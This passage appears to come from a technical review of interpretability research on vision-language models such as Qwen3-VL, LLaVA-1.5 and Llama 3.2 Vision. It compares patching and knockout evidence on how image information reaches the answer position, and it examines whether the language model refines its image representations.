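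Model size and wording made little difference. The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL relied mainly on the same route as the 4B version in all six conditions, although the 8B model followed the question tokens in only 79.5% of synthetic relation pairs. Rephrasing the question or starting the answer with words such as "The dog is located at" did not change the main route either. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL, though patching the question tokens had somewhat weaker effects.

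The special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the answer begin were not patched, so they kept the information from the first image. The test therefore can't rule out that, when the answer follows the image, the image information reached the final position through one of these tokens. In recognition, this would have to happen in late layers, because replacing the image tokens there still changes the answer.

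### When the prompt lists the possible answers

These results come from prompts that ask for a one-word answer without offering options. Salazar and colleagues also tried prompts that list the allowed answers, such as circle, square, star and triangle. With the list, the model relied more on the text-mediated route for recognition. Replacing the question tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer, which it had never done without the list. Accuracy on synthetic pictures was 100% with either prompt, so difficulty doesn't explain the shift. The list did not change the preferred route for the other two tasks.

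One possible reason is that the model can compare the listed words with the picture. The vector at "circle" can encode whether the picture contains a circle, and the model then only has to find the matching option at the final position. Without a list, the prompt contains no word for the shape.

This may explain much of the disagreement over LLaVA. Some of Zhang and colleagues' questions offer a choice, such as wood or metal, and others require a comparison between two objects. Neo and colleagues asked for the name of a single object. Each study may be right about the route for its own questions.

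Multiple-choice benchmarks may also make the text-mediated route look more common than it is in ordinary use. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models without cross-attention layers on questions with two or four options. They degraded an image with blur, noise or low light until the model answered wrongly, then replaced the image tokens' vectors at one layer with those from the clean image. In every model, this corrected the answer only up to a certain depth. After that, the positions following the image already held the information the model used to answer.

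The depth at which the repair stops working cannot identify the route, because Bhutani and colleagues treat all positions after the image as one group, including the final one. Their experiment does show that the two sources overlap. Write $I$ for the image vectors and $T$ for all the vectors after them, with $c$ for the clean run and $d$ for the degraded run. Restoring the image at layer $\ell$ gives the model $[I_c, T_d]$, while restoring the text gives $[I_d, T_c]$. If the first repairs the answer up to layer $\ell^*$ and the second starts to work at an earlier layer $\ell_{\text{text}}$, then between them

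$$\delta=\ell^*-\ell_{\text{text}}$$

is the number of layers in which either set of vectors is enough by itself. Bhutani and colleagues call this range a redundancy band. Within it, a model can lose one copy of the visual information and still answer correctly.

### When researchers block the preferred route

Salazar and colleagues ran knockouts on the same tasks, blocking one path at a time in every layer. The changes in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in percentage points, were:

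| Task | Images | Image to final position blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to final position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

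On recognition tasks, patching shows that when both routes are open, the model relies on the direct one, in which the final position reads the image tokens. Blocking this route doesn't hurt performance, because the model then gets the answer from the question tokens. A researcher who used only the knockout would wrongly conclude that the direct route is unimportant for recognition.

To test whether the question tokens hold the answer, Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and gave the question tokens their vectors from the run with the real image. Qwen3-VL-4B then answered correctly on all the synthetic pictures. On photographs, its accuracy was 81.9% for recognition, 94.9% for spatial relations and 95.8% for localisation. So the question tokens contain the object's identity even in a task where the final position normally gets it from the image.

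The result of this test also depends heavily on the measure. On synthetic localisation, the restoration score was only 0.08 even though accuracy was 100%. In 399 of 400 cases the model's most likely answer was "center", which was not one of the four allowed positions, but among those four it always ranked the right one highest. The low probability of the right answer reduced the restoration score but not the accuracy, which was based only on the ranking of the four positions.

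Blocking the question from reaching the final position did little harm either, even for spatial relations. The model may have switched to the direct route, or the special tokens may have carried the information, since the knockout didn't block them. Salazar and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

Experiments that add noise to the image can mislead in the same way as knockouts. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a photograph contained particular objects. They added noise to the photograph, then restored one part of the model's processing at a time. Restoring the output of attention at the final position had a strong effect in the middle layers. In a separate measurement, the final position's attention to both the object's patches and the object's name in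 the question rose sharply around layer 15.

Li and colleagues conclude that the final position combines information from the image and the question at this depth, which is consistent with the model using both routes. But when the image is noise, any restored source of visual information is the only one available, so a source that the model would normally ignore can look important. Attention weights don't establish which routes the model normally uses, because attention to the word "dog" may only give the final position the topic of the question.

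### LLaVA-1.5 is less able to switch

In the main patching tests, LLaVA-1.5 7B mostly resembled Qwen, except that it used the question tokens for localisation on synthetic pictures too. Its knockout results were very different from Qwen's. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image reduced LLaVA's recognition accuracy on synthetic shapes by 75.5 points, from 100% to 24.5%, which is exactly its accuracy without an image. The same block did not reduce accuracy in Qwen or InternVL.

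This seems to conflict with the patching result, which suggests that LLaVA recognises shapes by the direct route. Both results could hold if the question tokens contribute something other than the shape. Patching swaps vectors between two pictures that differ only in the shape, so it preserves the information they share, while knockout removes that information too. The question tokens may need to receive the general content of the image before the final position can form a useful query for the shape. This would fit the large early transfer that Zhang and colleagues found in the 13B model, most of which came from patches outside the objects in the question. Alternatively, knockout may give the question tokens vectors so unusual that later layers fail.

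LLaVA also lost more accuracy than Qwen when the final position could not attend to the question tokens. It dropped 16.5 points on synthetic recognition and 47.2 points on synthetic localisation, while Qwen lost nothing on either. LLaVA's results on synthetic spatial relations are less informative because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without an image.

The two newer models are therefore better able to switch routes. This makes Zhang and colleagues' knockout results on LLaVA more credible than similar results on Qwen would be, because LLaVA depends on its question tokens attending to the image. But that doesn't show that these tokens carry the specific fact that becomes the answer.

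Knockout can still help locate a transfer. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, Bhutani and colleagues blocked all text from attending to the image from a given layer onwards. The depth at which most answers survived was within two layers of the depth they found by patching. The results for Qwen2-VL were inconclusive. In Gemma 4, a model without a separate vision encoder, the two depths differed by about four layers on one benchmark but agreed on another.

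### The direct route in Llama 3.2 Vision

Saporita and colleagues tested both routes by knocking out attention in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. When the models answered questions about text in photographs, blocking the final position from attending to the image lowered the probability of the answer, even in layers after the question tokens had received information from the image. They conclude that all three models use the direct route to recognise letters and words. The result resembles the one for recognition tasks in Qwen3-VL, which also require identifying what is in the image without comparing objects.

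All three models showed the same direct reading when captioning. It continued through the late layers in Llama and Qwen2.5-VL but declined in LLaVA's last layers. Saporita and colleagues suggest that LLaVA already has all the necessary visual information by then. Llama has cross-attention layers at 28, 33 and 38, so it can still get information from the image close to its output. Qwen2.5-VL shares LLaVA's basic design but behaves more like Llama, so how the image enters the model can't by itself explain the difference. Qwen2.5-VL's direct reading was stronger than the other models' in the final layers on all three tasks.

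In a caption, the text-mediated route includes the words already written as well as the prompt. Each new word becomes the final position in turn and can attend to the text before it. For "a brown dog on a sofa", the vector at "dog" can already contain information about the sofa. Direct access to the image may still matter for captions because the model needs to find details it hasn't mentioned yet, and a general request for a description doesn't specify which ones.

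The route from image to answer changes when models write out their reasoning about a chart. All three models then depended strongly on attention from the final position to earlier text. In both designs, the final answer comes mainly from the written steps, so visual information that reaches it through text now passes through the model's own words. During the reasoning, LLaVA's text relied on the image more than the other models' text did. Saporita and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA being worse at reasoning in steps, but the comparison also uses far fewer questions for LLaVA.

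In all three models, the final position depended on the text in two ranges of layers. In the early layers, it probably receives information about what the prompt asks for. The second range comes after most of the visual information has reached the text, as expected if the final position gets that information through the text. However, blocking attention from the final position to the text removes the question as well as any visual information, so the drop in probability could come from losing either one.

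The switching that Salazar and colleagues found mainly limits what we can conclude from small drops. A drop after blocking the image is still good evidence that Llama's final position uses it, because neither the text nor the remaining cross-attention layers fully made up for the loss. The evidence is stronger because each knockout window leaves most of the cross-attention layers open. But a small drop is much weaker evidence that the final position doesn't use the image, since Llama might normally read a chart's values directly and fall back on the text only when researchers block that path. The relative sizes of the drops therefore can't establish which route Llama normally relies on more.

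The same applies to Llama 90B. It kept almost its full score when Palacios and colleagues switched off both the earliest and the late cross-attention layers, but the late layers may still supply part of the answer when they are on. Their benchmarks also required mostly short answers, whereas Llama 11B continued to read directly from the image in its late layers when it was writing captions.

### Patching a cross-attention model

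Researchers have patched cross-attention models, but apparently no one has used patching to compare the two routes in a modern one. Saporita and colleagues report that Palit and colleagues adapted patching to BLIP and found that vectors in BLIP's later layers affect the answer. The closest experiment on Llama 3.2 Vision is in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 11B version and four concatenation models. It examines why the models sometimes answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in the picture.

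Their method adds strong noise to the visual input, then restores the output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time. For each step, they compare how much the restoration helps on questions the model normally gets right and on those it gets wrong. They call the group of steps that help more on the first set the grounding pathway, and the group with the opposite pattern the hallucination pathway. They identify each step by its layer and type, not by token position, so the experiment can't show whether visual information reached the final position directly or through the question.

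Liu and colleagues' study does add evidence about the depth of fusion. In Llama, the step most strongly associated with correct answers was the cross-attention at layer 3, the first place where the image can enter. The importance of this layer was in doubt because Llama 90B can do without it. The result supports Saporita and colleagues' finding that fusion in the smaller model starts there. But Liu and colleagues rank the steps by the difference between correct and incorrect answers, which doesn't measure how much visual information each step supplies.

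Salazar and colleagues' main test would work in Llama with few changes. A researcher could give the model a picture of a brown dog through its eight cross-attention layers, while replacing the vectors at the question tokens and the image marker with those from a run with a picture of a black dog. The answer "brown" would mean that the final position was getting the colour from the image features, while "black" would mean that the colour was coming through the text.

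### One token that carries the image

In some models, much of the visual information passes through a single special token after the image. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied this end-of-image token, which marks where the image stops and the text begins, in six concatenation models. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on images and text, while LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U started from trained language models. LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral produce only text, and the other four can also generate images.

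Serra and colleagues blocked later text from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. The table shows scores for answering questions (VQAv2), writing captions (MS-COCO) and grouping photographs of animals by class (ImageNet). Each task uses a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a task.

| Model | Task | Intact model | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
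|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B | Animal classes | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3 | Animal classes | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
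| LLaVA-OneVision | Animal classes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, blocking the end-of-image token hurts performance more than blocking the whole image. Emu3 shows a weaker version of this pattern and depends more on the image tokens when answering questions. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U barely use the end-of-image token and fail without the image tokens.

Patching supports the same conclusion. Serra and colleagues replaced the end-of-image vector with one from a photograph of another animal and left every image token unchanged. At the most effective layers, Chameleon then favoured the other animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, while LLaVA-OneVision's answers did not change. Because the original image tokens were still available, Chameleon's and Emu3's reliance on the end-of-image vector can't be a fallback that appears only when researchers remove the normal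 route.

In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token receives between 66% and 86% of the attention that text gives to the image part of the prompt. Its vector contains almost no information about which animal is in the picture, while the end-of-image vector contains a lot, so anyone relying on attention weights alone would have misidentified the token that carries this information.

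Janus and VILA-U can generate images but spread the transfer over many tokens, so that ability alone isn't enough to produce this gate. Serra and colleagues propose that three conditions together produce it: learning to generate images, training from scratch on both kinds of data, and using an image encoder that records local visual detail instead of meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 meet all three, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each condition.

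Training can also remove the model's dependence on the end-of-image token. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with that token hidden from the text, other tokens gradually took over its role, and blocking it afterwards did much less harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left the dependence in place.

### Markers that remember video frames

The markers after video frames, which Böhle and colleagues use as gist tokens, have a similar role. They tested these markers in Qwen2.5-VL 3B with added cross-attention layers. These layers attend jointly to the latest frame and the text since it appeared, so the model is a hybrid of the two designs. When the question arrives, the model can no longer attend to the earlier frames, of which there are up to 179, so any remaining information about them has to come from the markers.

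On average, this model scored 3.9% below the original Qwen2.5-VL on video benchmarks. That figure includes the effects of both changing the fusion design and losing direct access to earlier frames. To isolate the second effect, Böhle and colleagues also trained a version of the cross-attention model that could attend to all the frames at once. Compared with that version, relying on the markers lowered the six reported scores by an average of 1.9 points. The drop ranged from 1.0 point on NExT-QA, which asks about actions and their order, to 4.3 points on VideoMME with subtitles.

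A model given only the final frame would also answer some of the questions correctly, so these small losses don't measure how much information the markers retain. Blocking the markers after training, as Serra and colleagues did with the end-of-image token, would show how many answers depend on them.

Chameleon's end-of-image token and these video markers both take in visual information before the question appears, and the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Unlike question tokens, they can't select the object or property the question is about, so they have to store a general summary. Chameleon's results suggest that such a summary leaves out some of the information needed for captioning. With only the end-of-image token available, the model grouped animals by class as well as before, but its caption score fell by almost half.

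Chameleon learned in training to depend on one marker token, even though its text can attend to every image token at every layer. The video model has to rely on its marker because the attention mask blocks every other path to the earlier frames. Llama 3.2 Vision has a similar restriction when text separates two images. With a single image, all the text after it can use cross-attention, so the architecture doesn't force Llama to store a summary in its image marker.

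## Does the language model refine the image representation?

LLaVA's language model changes its image states from layer to layer, and some of them come to resemble words for what their patches show. Llama 3.2 Vision's language model never updates the image features. LLaVA-1.5 keeps almost all of its benchmark score when researchers retrain it without any image updates, so the updates probably matter mainly for tasks that need exact positions or fine detail.

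### Fixed features, new projections

In LLaVA, a patch on the dog's paw can collect information about the dog's head from patches earlier in the sequence, and the feed-forward networks can combine features that the projector left separate.

In Llama, the cross-attention layer at depth $\ell$ computes a key and a value from the same feature $x_j$ that every other cross-attention layer uses:

$$k_j^{(\ell)}=W_K^{(\ell)}x_j,\qquad v_j^{(\ell)}=W_V^{(\ell)}x_j$$

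Only the matrices differ between layers, so the eight cross-attention layers of the 11B model produce eight projections of each feature. One layer can extract a patch's colour and another its texture, provided that $x_j$ already contains both. Apart from rescaling, these projections are linear. They can't compute whether a patch is both brown and part of a dog unless the encoder has already represented that combination, and they can't add information from neighbouring patches. The text positions can combine features in these ways, but only after they have received information from the image.

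Some cross-attention models do update the image representation. Böhle and colleagues cite StreamChat, a video model that passes its image features through extra feed-forward networks throughout the language model.

### Image states that decode to words

Neo and colleagues first tested where LLaVA-1.5 7B holds information about an object when the image enters the language model. In photographs where the object covered only 2–4% of the picture, they replaced some of the projected patch vectors with an average vector and asked the model for a description. Replacing the object's own patches, about 13 on average, made the model leave out a third of the objects it had named before. Replacing the adjacent patches as well, about 33 in total, made it leave out 72%. Replacing 40 random patches made it leave out only 2%. Most of the information about an object is therefore in or next to the patches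 that show it.

At this point the vectors don't resemble words. To see whether that changes, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image states of 170 photographs with much larger objects. For each photograph, they picked the layer where the most patches of the object decoded to its name. On average, 23.7% of the object's patches did so at that layer, and the layer was number 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. Some patches decoded to finer details, such as "diam" for the diamond pattern on a sweater.

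In a similar example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches of a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers, but to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. The question comes after the image, so the model produces these words from the image alone.

The 23.7% is hard to interpret as a measure of how much the model recognises. Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises it, while counting only the object's name lowers it, because a more specific word counts as a miss. In Qwen2-VL 2B the figure was 6.5%, with the best layer at 25.1 of 29 on average. Neo and colleagues see the same late alignment in both models, but most of Qwen's image states do not decode to the right name even in its best layer.

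The low figures may come from the logit lens itself. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image states with vectors for words in running text, instead of with single vocabulary entries. It finds image states interpretable throughout the network and concludes that earlier methods underestimated how interpretable they are. Even when image states were compared with the model's input vectors for words, 34–62% of image tokens were interpretable from the input layer onwards in models built on the OLMo language model, but under 20% were in models built on Qwen2. Qwen's poor result with the logit lens may therefore reflect its vocabulary more than its image states. If the early layers already contain the content, much of the later drift towards words is a change in how that content is represented.

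The drift doesn't continue steadily to the end either. *BASIC* (2025) matched each image state to its closest text token. Meaningless matches became meaningful in the shallow layers, but many states in the deep layers matched the end-of-text token.

A decoded word may also describe something outside its patch. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the lens to link each patch to words such as "cat" or "bottle". This works only to the extent that each patch's vector still represents that patch, and attention between patches can mix in information from elsewhere. Neo and colleagues found number words, perhaps counts, at background patches in a photograph of apples. Replacing the input vectors at those patches did not remove the numbers or change the model's description, so they suspect the numbers are an artefact of the language model's processing.

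The timing is another reason to doubt that LLaVA needs these words. The matches peak around layer 25, several layers after the point where Song and colleagues could remove the image with little effect on accuracy. For some naming questions, the final position still takes information from the object's patches in late layers, but most of the visual information has reached the text tokens before the matches peak.

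### Retraining LLaVA without image updates

The logit lens shows that image states change, but not whether the changes help. *ViCA* tests this by removing them. Liu and colleagues first examined LLaVA-1.5 7B layer by layer. They measured how much each layer altered the image states, then disabled the update and measured the effect on the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

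Here $p(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ in the intact model and $p'(y)$ is its probability without the update. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Attention changed the image states substantially in layers 6 to 17, and the feed-forward networks did so from layer 5 to the end. But disabling these updates noticeably affected the output only in layers 6 to 11 for attention and 5 to 11 for the feed-forward networks. The updates in the late layers, where the image states decode most clearly to words, therefore hardly affect the answer.

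Liu and colleagues then removed image updates from every layer, with and without retraining the model. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, relative to the original LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Version | Without retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No attention updates to image states | 91.7% | 100.2% |
| No feed-forward updates to image states | 71.2% | 99.2% |
| Neither kind of update | – | 98.8% |
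| Neither, and text reads the image in only 8 layers (ViCA) | – | 97.8% |

For comparison, the original model scored 46.2% when its text could not attend to the image. Removing the feed-forward updates without retraining eliminated more than half of the image's contribution to the score. Some of that loss may come from giving later layers vectors unlike those they were trained on, but the loss still shows that the original LLaVA depends on these updates. A version trained without them does almost as well. After retraining with both kinds of update removed, the 3B model scored 100.3% of its original score and the 13B model scored 97.4%.

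Liu and colleagues conclude that the projected image vectors are already well aligned with the language model's representations. That conclusion is too strong for the original LLaVA, given the 71.2%. In the retrained versions, the projector learned to produce vectors that every layer could use without further processing, and the language model learned to use them. The vision encoder probably didn't take over that processing, because the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe keeps it frozen.

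### Eight reading layers at 4% of the cost

ViCA also lets the text attend to the image in only some layers. Liu and colleagues kept this attention in the layers where it changed the text vectors most. In the 7B model these are layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14, which fits the transfers that Zhang and colleagues found in the early and middle layers of the larger LLaVA. The 13B model also uses eight layers, all between 0 and 16. The 3B model uses nine, seven of them between layers 14 and 23.

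Performance depends on which layers allow the text to attend to the image. Without retraining, the 7B model kept 93.5% of its score when only the eight selected layers allowed this, and 63.0% when only the other 24 did.

Removing the updates saves most of the computation on the image. For $n$ image tokens, $t$ text tokens, a residual stream of width $D$ and a feed-forward network of width $m$, the number of arithmetic operations falls from

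$$32\times 2\,\big(4nD^2+2D(n^2+nt)+3nDm\big)\approx 7.65\ \text{trillion}$$

to

$$8\times 2\,\big(2nD^2+2Dnt\big)\approx 0.31\ \text{trillion}$$

In the original model, each layer computes a query, a key, a value and an output for every image token ($4nD^2$), computes the attention involving the image, and runs the feed-forward network ($3nDm$). ViCA computes only the image's keys and values and the text's attention to them, and only in a quarter of the layers. This cuts the image computation to 4.1% of the original, and the model processes a prompt 3.5 times as fast.

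Like Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, ViCA has eight reading layers and fixed image vectors. But it keeps LLaVA's joint attention to image and text, reuses the language model's own matrices and trains the language model on images. Comparing ViCA with LLaVA is therefore a cleaner test of fixed image vectors than comparing Llama with LLaVA, which also differ in those three ways.

### Tasks where the updates may matter

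ViCA's scores drop more on harder visual tasks. On eight benchmarks that test skills such as reading text, finding small details and understanding diagrams, the 7B model kept 94.3% of the original score. On tests that require a box around a described object, it kept only 74.8%.

The location results combine a strict measure, which requires the predicted box to overlap sufficiently with the correct box, and a looser one, which considers only the predicted box's centre. Averaged over the five test sets, ViCA kept about 63% of the original model's strict score and 87% of its loose score. ViCA usually finds roughly the right place but draws the box less accurately than the original.

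Fixed image vectors are only one possible cause of ViCA's less accurate boxes, because ViCA also stops text tokens from attending to the image in 24 layers. Liu and colleagues don't report location scores for the version that keeps the image vectors fixed but lets text tokens attend to the image in every layer. If that version produced accurate boxes, the cause would be the 24 layers without attention to the image.

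The experiment also covers only LLaVA-1.5 and single images. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain newer models, partly because their full training data isn't always public. Refinement may matter more in those models, as the layer-skipping results for LLaVA-OneVision 4B suggest. But that test involved no retraining, and LLaVA-1.5 also depends on its updates to the image representation until it is retrained.

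### Adding updates to a cross-attention model

Böhle and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, starting with a cross-attention model built on Helium1, a language model with 2 billion weights, and passing its image states through the language model's feed-forward networks. The cross-attention layers in this version also attend to the text between the image and the current token.

| Benchmarks | Fixed image states | With feed-forward updates |
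|---|---|---|
| Documents and charts | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Text in photographs | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| General questions | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| Average | 54.7 | 56.0 |

The updates improved performance on documents and text in photographs, where small details matter, but slightly reduced it on general questions. The gain is modest given how much memory the updates use during training.

Böhle and colleagues froze the vision encoder in this test to save memory, which may exaggerate the benefit. In their main experiments, they trained its last four layers, so the encoder could adapt its features to documents before the language model received them. With a frozen encoder, the feed-forward networks have to do any such adapting. Repeating the test with a trainable encoder would show how much of the benefit remains.

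This experiment changes each patch separately, without letting patches exchange information inside the language model, so it can't show whether that exchange would also help. In LLaVA-1.5, retraining without attention updates didn't lower performance on average. On the tasks tested so far, the exchange between patches that Llama lacks seems to be the least important part of the refinement.

### What the vision encoder does beforehand

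Llama's patches exchange information before they reach the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues traced such exchanges in the vision encoders of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. They used activation patching, swapping some of the encoder's vectors between two simple scatter plots that differed slightly.

At the encoder's first layer, replacing only the patches that contained data points changed the answer every time, in all three models. In deeper layers, replacing those patches tended to have less effect relative to replacing all the patches, which had more effect than replacing either the data-point patches or the background patches alone. Information about a point had spread to other patches, and the models used both groups of patches together.

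Llama's language model can't continue this exchange, but the features it receives from five intermediate encoder layers partly make up for that. The early features should represent a point's position and shape close to where the point appears, while the final features contain more context, and each cross-attention layer can use this mixture differently. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 receive only the encoder's final features, so their language models can't use any detail that those features have lost.

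### Reading positions from a scatter plot

Tartaglini and colleagues also tested whether information is lost when it passes from the encoder to the language model. Their benchmark, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about 768 scatter plots. Each plot contains up to 16 points with different combinations of shape and colour, at whole-number positions on an 8 by 8 grid. The questions ask for the number of points, a point's coordinates, the distance between two points, the point with the highest or lowest value, and the mean position. InternVL3 answered 69.3% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and Llama 55.0%.

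To locate the errors, they trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of each kind of point, such as the red square, from the vectors in one layer. They trained the probes on 1,200 images and tested them on 400 others with combinations of horizontal and vertical position that did not appear in training.

In the vision encoders of all three models, the probes were right every time. In the language models the results differed:

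- In Llama, accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer and then rose gradually, but never reached the encoder's level.
- In LLaVA-OneVision, it fell sharply and did not recover.
- In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout.

The two concatenation models have the best and worst results, with Llama between them, so the results don't divide the models by architecture. Llama's early jump supports the view that fusion in the 11B model starts at layer 3.

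Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the hand-off from vision to language, and their other tests support this. When they asked the models to list the coordinates of every point, Llama's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from a peak of 60% to 20%. InternVL3 stayed near 100%. Supplying the correct coordinates as text substantially improved the answers of the two weaker models.

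The probes probably overstate how much information disappears, though. Each encoder probe receives the vectors of all the patches, joined in a fixed order, so it can tell where a red square is from which part of the input it affects. The language-model probes read the tokens of the text prompt, none of which corresponds to a place in the image. They can succeed only if the model has encoded the coordinates in the text vectors.

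In the concatenation models, the coordinates may also remain in the image states, where the final position can read them directly but the probes on the prompt can't detect them. LLaVA-OneVision's poor coordinate lists suggest that it loses or misreads coordinates, but the drop in probe accuracy doesn't measure how much.

The gap in Llama was even wider for distances. Probes predicted the distance between two points perfectly from the encoder's vectors but failed on the language model's. However, Llama normally solves these questions by writing down the coordinates and applying the distance formula, so it doesn't need to store the distance in the prompt's vectors before it starts to write.

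### Can training fix the hand-off?

Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in each model on 100,000 examples from these tasks and four others. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Task | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | InternVL3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 63.5% → 99.3% | 65.8% → 86.8% | 63.9% → 100.0% |
| Coordinates of a point | 63.9% → 91.7% | 41.9% → 88.0% | 91.5% → 99.2% |
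| Distance | 56.6% → 87.3% | 33.8% → 36.3% | 69.7% → 87.7% |
| Highest or lowest point | 50.8% → 68.1% | 66.3% → 65.2% | 80.5% → 88.5% |
| Mean position | 43.5% → 50.5% | 52.5% → 94.2% | 22.0% → 93.3% |

After fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy at reading coordinates rose to 91.7%, above that of the fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, even though Llama's language model still couldn't update the image features. A language model can evidently read positions fairly accurately from features it can't update, at least when training can also adjust the encoder. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the limits are architectural because no model reached perfect accuracy on every task, but that conclusion looks doubtful for reading coordinates.

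Finding the mean position of several points is the only task on which both concatenation models clearly beat Llama after fine-tuning. The concatenation models might combine the points' positions in their image states before the text tokens attend to them. But attention is a weighted average, so a cross-attention layer that attended equally to all the points could also compute their mean position. The models also differ in their encoders, language models and original training, and any of these could account for the result. Retraining LLaVA-OneVision with image vectors that stay fixed across the language model's layers, then testing it on this task, would show whether updating the vectors is responsible.

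### What to measure in Llama instead

In LLaVA, image states drift towards words, and object information moves from patch to patch. Neither finding has a counterpart in Llama's language model, but researchers can still make related measurements. Neo and colleagues' replacement test needs almost no change. A researcher could replace the features of the dog's patches with average ones before the first cross-attention layer and see whether Llama still mentions the dog. This would show how far the encoder has spread the object's information before the language model receives it. To follow the spreading, researchers can use probes and patching inside the encoder, as Tartaglini and colleagues did.

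A version of the logit lens can also decode what an individual patch would contribute at each cross-attention layer. If every head in layer $\ell$ attended only to patch $j$, its attention step would add

$$u_j^{(\ell)}=\tanh(a_\ell)\,W_O^{(\ell)}W_V^{(\ell)}x_j$$

to the text vector, where $W_O^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's output matrix. Multiplying $u_j^{(\ell)}$ by the vocabulary matrix gives the words that the patch would make more likely. The gate belongs in the formula because a negative value would reverse the effect and make those words less likely. If a dog patch decoded to "brown" at layer 8 and "dog" at layer 18, the two layers would be extracting different information from the same feature. It would not mean that Llama had refined its representation of the patch.

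Attention weights can help interpret such a result. Lee and colleagues found that text tokens in Llama 11B attend to many of the same patches at different depths. They can still retrieve different information each time, because the query is computed from a text vector that earlier layers have updated.

Researchers can switch off cross-attention layers to find out how much the later readings of the image add. Palacios and colleagues did this progressively in Llama 90B, starting from either the first or the last layer. These tests measure how the text uses the image at each depth. That use depends partly on the updated image states in LLaVA, but only on the text vectors and the layers' own matrices in Llama.

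## Do attention heads and image patches divide the work in the same way?

Some attention heads in concatenation models find the object that a question mentions, like some cross-attention heads in BLIP. An early comparison of the two designs concluded otherwise, but it examined a different kind of token in each model and left out many of LLaVA's important heads.

Both designs also spread the work unevenly over the image patches. LLaVA names an object using a small share of its image tokens. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B loses little accuracy when most of its cross-attention layers receive only half of the image features, though this is partly because neighbouring patches carry similar information.

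### Testing heads with pairs of photographs

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to find the most important heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 7B. BLIP's text encoder has 144 cross-attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and LLaVA has 1,024 self-attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers).

Earlier patching work on BLIP had corrupted the image with random noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced the image with another photograph that differed in one property, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy lying on grass. With noise, only the last feed-forward layers seemed to matter. The middle layers seemed to matter when they used photograph pairs, and also in a separate test that changed words in the question.

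Every question offered two options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The table shows how often each model gave exactly the expected answer.

| Dataset | What differs between the photographs | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object, such as a modern or ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

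Even a wrong capital letter counted as an error in the scoring. For BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues then used 500 correctly answered questions per dataset.

They ran the model on the changed photograph and replaced one head's output with its output from the original run. They measured the effect in logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $z_c$ for the logit of the correct option and $z_w$ for that of the wrong one, the effect of the head is

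$$\left(z_c-z_w\right)_{\text{patched}}-\left(z_c-z_w\right)_{\text{changed photograph}}$$

A head counted as universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average on every task. Some heads met this standard only when the photograph changed, some only when the words changed, and some in both cases.

| Model | Photograph only | Words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
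| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 12 | 2 | 7 |

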